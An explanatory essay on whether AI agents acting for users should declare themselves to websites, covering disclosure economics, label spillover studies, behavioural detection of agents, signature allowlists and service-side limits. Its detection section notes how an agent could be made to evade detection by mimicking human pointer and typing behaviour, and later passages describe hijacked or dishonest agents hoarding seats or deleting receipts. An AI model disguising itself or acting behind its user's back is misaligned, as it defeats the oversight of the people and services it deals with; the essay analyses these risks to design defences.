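| 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% | 3% | €9.00 | The 1% operator (would pay €3) and the 2% operator (€6) |
| 3%, 4%, 5% | 4% | €12.00 | The 3% operator (€9) |
| 4%, 5% | 4.5% | €13.50 | The 4% operator (€12) |
| 5% | 5% | €15.00 | Nobody |

Even if the worst operator stays silent, the airline can now work out that operator's rate without anyone having to pass a law or catch a liar.

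### Why agents may not unravel

Unravelling depends on disclosure being cheap. If proving a dispute rate cost €2 per booking, unravelling would stop with two operators still silent, because the operator with a 4% dispute rate would pay €14 if it disclosed and €13.50 if it stayed silent. At €5, only the best operator would disclose, and above €6 none would. For agents, the largest cost is probably lost business, since a website can block an agent that identifies itself. If Operator X earns €35 per booking and loses one booking in five by declaring its agent, disclosure costs it an average of €7 per booking.

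The airline must also be able to check the claim. A card network could confirm a dispute rate, but it would be much harder to prove that an agent is loyal to its user. An operator that opened last week has no record to show. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that when some sellers have no evidence, buyers can't safely assume that a silent seller is hiding bad evidence, so sellers with bad evidence can stay silent too.

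The most serious problem is that the airline may not know when an agent is staying silent. The table applies only if the airline can tell agents from people, but an undeclared agent may look like a customer using Chrome. Suppose that people make 95 of every 100 undeclared bookings, with a dispute rate of 1%, and the worst operator's agents make the other five. The average rate is 1.2%, so the surcharge for silence falls from €15 to €3.60. An operator with a 2% rate would pay €6 if it declared its agents, so it saves money by staying silent. If the airline still treated silence as a sign of a high dispute rate, it would mostly punish people, who have no agent to declare.

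Even when people can see that someone has withheld information, they often aren't suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game. A sender learned a secret number from one to five and could reveal it or say nothing, but couldn't lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high.

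In theory, every sender with a number above one should reveal it. In practice, senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when a sender stayed silent. On average, senders predicted these guesses accurately, so withholding low numbers made sense.

The receivers' mistake depended on a lack of repeated feedback. The airline's fraud team gets some feedback because disputed charges eventually come back to it. The clerk who answers Ana's emails rarely finds out who or what wrote them, and so has less chance to learn what a missing label means.

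### What labels do to everything without one

If honest agents label themselves, people may start to assume that anything unlabelled is human. Astral (2026), an account that declares itself an AI agent, argues in *The Disclosure Paradox* that good-faith disclosure therefore helps spam rings and influence campaigns hide. The essay has no data, but researchers have measured a similar effect with news and images.

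In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when warnings appeared on some false headlines, people believed the unmarked ones slightly more. They called this the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

Labelling only some AI-generated images can also make unlabelled content seem more authentic. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports this effect in two experiments with 11,044 people. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan measured its size in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI-generated or altered images, and asked whether the events had really happened. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, and a third group saw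 none. On a scale from 0 to 1, labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.09 and raised that of unlabelled images by 0.019.

Most of that increase may have been for genuine photographs, which would be harmless or even useful. The increase for unlabelled AI images was only 0.011 and wasn't statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to settle the matter.

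In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) found, more worryingly, that 1,354 people judging news posts treated labels on AI images as evidence about whether the claims were true. With labels, participants were slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI images (84.9% correct, against 82.1% without labels), but they believed more false claims with ordinary photographs and fewer true claims with labelled AI images. When the researchers left some AI images unlabelled, participants were more likely to believe the false claims attached to them.

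Other experiments have found little or no spillover. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention an earlier study of headlines that found none. *It Works When It Works* offers an explanation for such results. In its experiment, labels made later unlabelled images seem more authentic, but they also made people more sceptical in general, and the two effects almost cancelled out.

None of these studies involved agents, so any conclusion about agents is an inference. The closest parallel is the airline's clerk, who, after seeing hundreds of labelled emails, might trust an unlabelled one from a scammer's agent a little more than before. The image studies suggest that the change would be small. A server's owner can prevent this mistake by programming the server to give no weight to a missing signature. The clerk's email system could mark unlabelled messages as "sender not checked", so that the clerk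 doesn't assume they passed a check.

### Agents that look like their users

An agent that signs its requests from a server is still easy to recognise if it stops signing, because its traffic comes from a data centre. It is much harder to recognise an agent that runs in the user's own browser. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) explains that such an agent uses a real browser with an ordinary user-agent string, often on a home connection. If Ana is already logged in, the airline also receives her usual cookies.

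Websites can still detect a silent agent from its behaviour. Wang and colleagues built a website where seven agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. The students moved the mouse in continuous curves, whereas the agents' pointers jumped straight to each button. Some agents typed with only milliseconds between keystrokes, and others pasted whole phrases. A classifier trained on these differences and on details of the browser detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection detected one.

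*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) got even better results by adding network data. Its classifier distinguished six agents from one another, from people and from older crawlers with 100% accuracy. So for now, undeclared agents can often be detected.

Both experiments tested agents that the classifiers had been trained on, on websites the researchers controlled, and the agents weren't trying to hide. When Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on a kind of task it hadn't been trained on, its score from behaviour alone fell as low as 0.63 out of 1, although adding browser details kept it above 0.93. A developer who wanted to evade detection could make an agent move the pointer in curves and type more slowly, and Wang and colleagues expect an arms race between evasion and detection.

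A good detector can also flag many people by mistake. Suppose the airline gets a million visits, 20,000 of them by undeclared agents, and its detector catches every agent but wrongly flags 1% of people. It would flag 9,800 people, about a third of all flagged visitors. Some people are probably more likely to be flagged than others, such as blind people who use a screen reader and never touch a mouse, or people whose password manager fills in forms instantly.

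Detection also doesn't establish who sent the software, which is the most useful thing to know. Even if the airline is sure that software is clicking, it can't tell from the mouse movements whether Ana or a thief sent it.

### Turning away everyone without a signature

The airline could avoid the arms race by refusing every request that lacks a valid signature. But ordinary browsers don't sign requests with Web Bot Auth, so the airline would lose nearly all its human customers. To keep them, it would have to admit people some other way, such as through an account, a puzzle or a check on their device. People could no longer look at fares anonymously unless an issuer gave them anonymous credentials. Puzzles may not keep agents out, since some agents can solve them.

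Small developers can create a key and sign requests, as anyone can, but a website that has never heard of them has little reason to admit their agents. Websites therefore tend to rely on lists of approved agents, and whoever keeps a popular list gains power over newcomers.

Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, criticizes Cloudflare for listing only agents with enough traffic and removing those whose traffic dies down. A new AI travel agent could be unable to join the list without traffic, or to get much traffic without joining. Nemethi supports signatures and accepts that vetting makes the list more reliable for Cloudflare's customers, but wants a neutral directory that doesn't depend on one company.

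Cloudflare's size makes the criticism more serious. *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, a 2025 Tech Policy Press article about the company's blocking of AI crawlers, says that roughly 20% of all websites use Cloudflare. The article warns that large companies will pay for access while academic researchers and small startups lose it.

Cloudflare and its customers both influence which agents websites block. Cloudflare presents Web Bot Auth as a tool that makes it easier for websites to decide which agents to admit, and calls its principles for responsible bots "starting points". Websites can change their settings, and any company can verify the signatures without Cloudflare. But Cloudflare chooses the default settings, which many customers will leave unchanged. Its September block on AI agents, for example, affected many websites whose owners had made no decision about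 agents. A list maintained by several organisations, with published criteria and a way to appeal, would address more of Nemethi's complaint than a settings page does.

### Limits that apply to everyone

A website can also protect itself without finding out who or what is visiting. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for senior leaders from the consultancy Public Digital, Loosemore (2026) combines this approach with checks on agents that do declare themselves. For a declared agent, the service verifies the operator's signature and confirms that the user's permission covers the exact action requested. It then applies its own limits, carries out the request and sends the user a receipt. If a check fails, it refuses the request and gives a reason.

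An undeclared agent avoids the first two checks by using the same pages as a person. Loosemore therefore wants the limits to cover any action with serious consequences, whoever seems to be taking it. A service should treat a valid login as evidence that somebody controls the account, not as proof that a human clicked the button. The limits also help when an attacker hijacks a declared agent.

The airline could cap how much one account spends in a day. This would limit the damage from a faulty or hijacked agent, but it would also hinder someone buying tickets for a large family.

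Before an unusual or irreversible purchase, the service asks the user directly for confirmation. EU payment rules already require something like this for many online card payments, where the bank asks the customer to approve a specific amount and payee. The request has to reach the user somewhere the agent can't answer it. An agent that controls the user's browser and reads their email can click a link in a confirmation message, so a fingerprint check on the user's phone would be safer.

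The airline could take a €20 deposit for each seat it holds and refund the money when the customer buys or releases the seat in time. Ana would barely notice, but someone holding 200 seats would have €4,000 tied up. The deposit wouldn't deter a reseller who expected to buy and resell every seat.

A receipt lets Ana learn what someone has done in her name in time to object. Like a confirmation, it is useless if the agent can delete it before she sees it.

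**Reversible actions.** Airlines selling tickets in the United States must generally either hold a fare for 24 hours or let customers cancel for free within that time, if the flight is at least a week away. With a rule like this, Ana could undo a booking for the wrong week without proving who was at fault. But a dishonest agent could repeatedly book and cancel, keeping seats from other customers.

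These limits can also give operators a reason to declare their agents. Suppose the airline asks for new confirmation of any purchase above €200, unless a signed permission already covers it. If an undeclared agent finds a €310 fare at 3 a.m., it has to wake Ana or wait, while a declared agent with a signed permission can buy the ticket immediately. The airline rewards disclosure without having to detect undeclared agents. The reward has to be worth more than the bookings operators lose by declaring their agents, so it would have little effect at an airline that bans agents outright.

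### Harm that stays within the limits

Only a limit per person would stop a buyer from using many accounts to get around a cap on each one. If a reseller's 200 agents each buy one €310 ticket, they spend €62,000 without any account exceeding a €400 cap.

Limits also don't show whom to warn about a faulty agent or who should compensate a victim. An investigator trying to connect small frauds at 50 companies would have 50 sets of receipts, perhaps with no name in common.

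Some actions can't be undone. If an agent sends Ana's medical details to a stranger, a later correction won't make the stranger forget them. A spending cap doesn't stop an agent from posting fake reviews, and it doesn't help the clerk recognize that an AI wrote the email.

Public services have fewer of these options. A government can hardly ask people for a deposit before they claim a benefit, for example. Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show how the parts of this approach might work together, but doesn't know whether it will work for benefits, health or housing. In November, after four UK regulators published an open letter about personal agents, Loosemore (2026) complained in *Latest Agentic Score* that no senior figure in the UK government had published a position on agents that use public services on behalf of citizens.

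A service can also receive more legitimate requests than it can handle. The briefing describes a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform to file them. People were using AI to exercise a right they already had, so checking permissions or sending receipts would not have reduced the number of objections. A fee or a longer form might have, but would also have discouraged people with a good case and little money or time. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, warn that measures against such surges can make access less equal.
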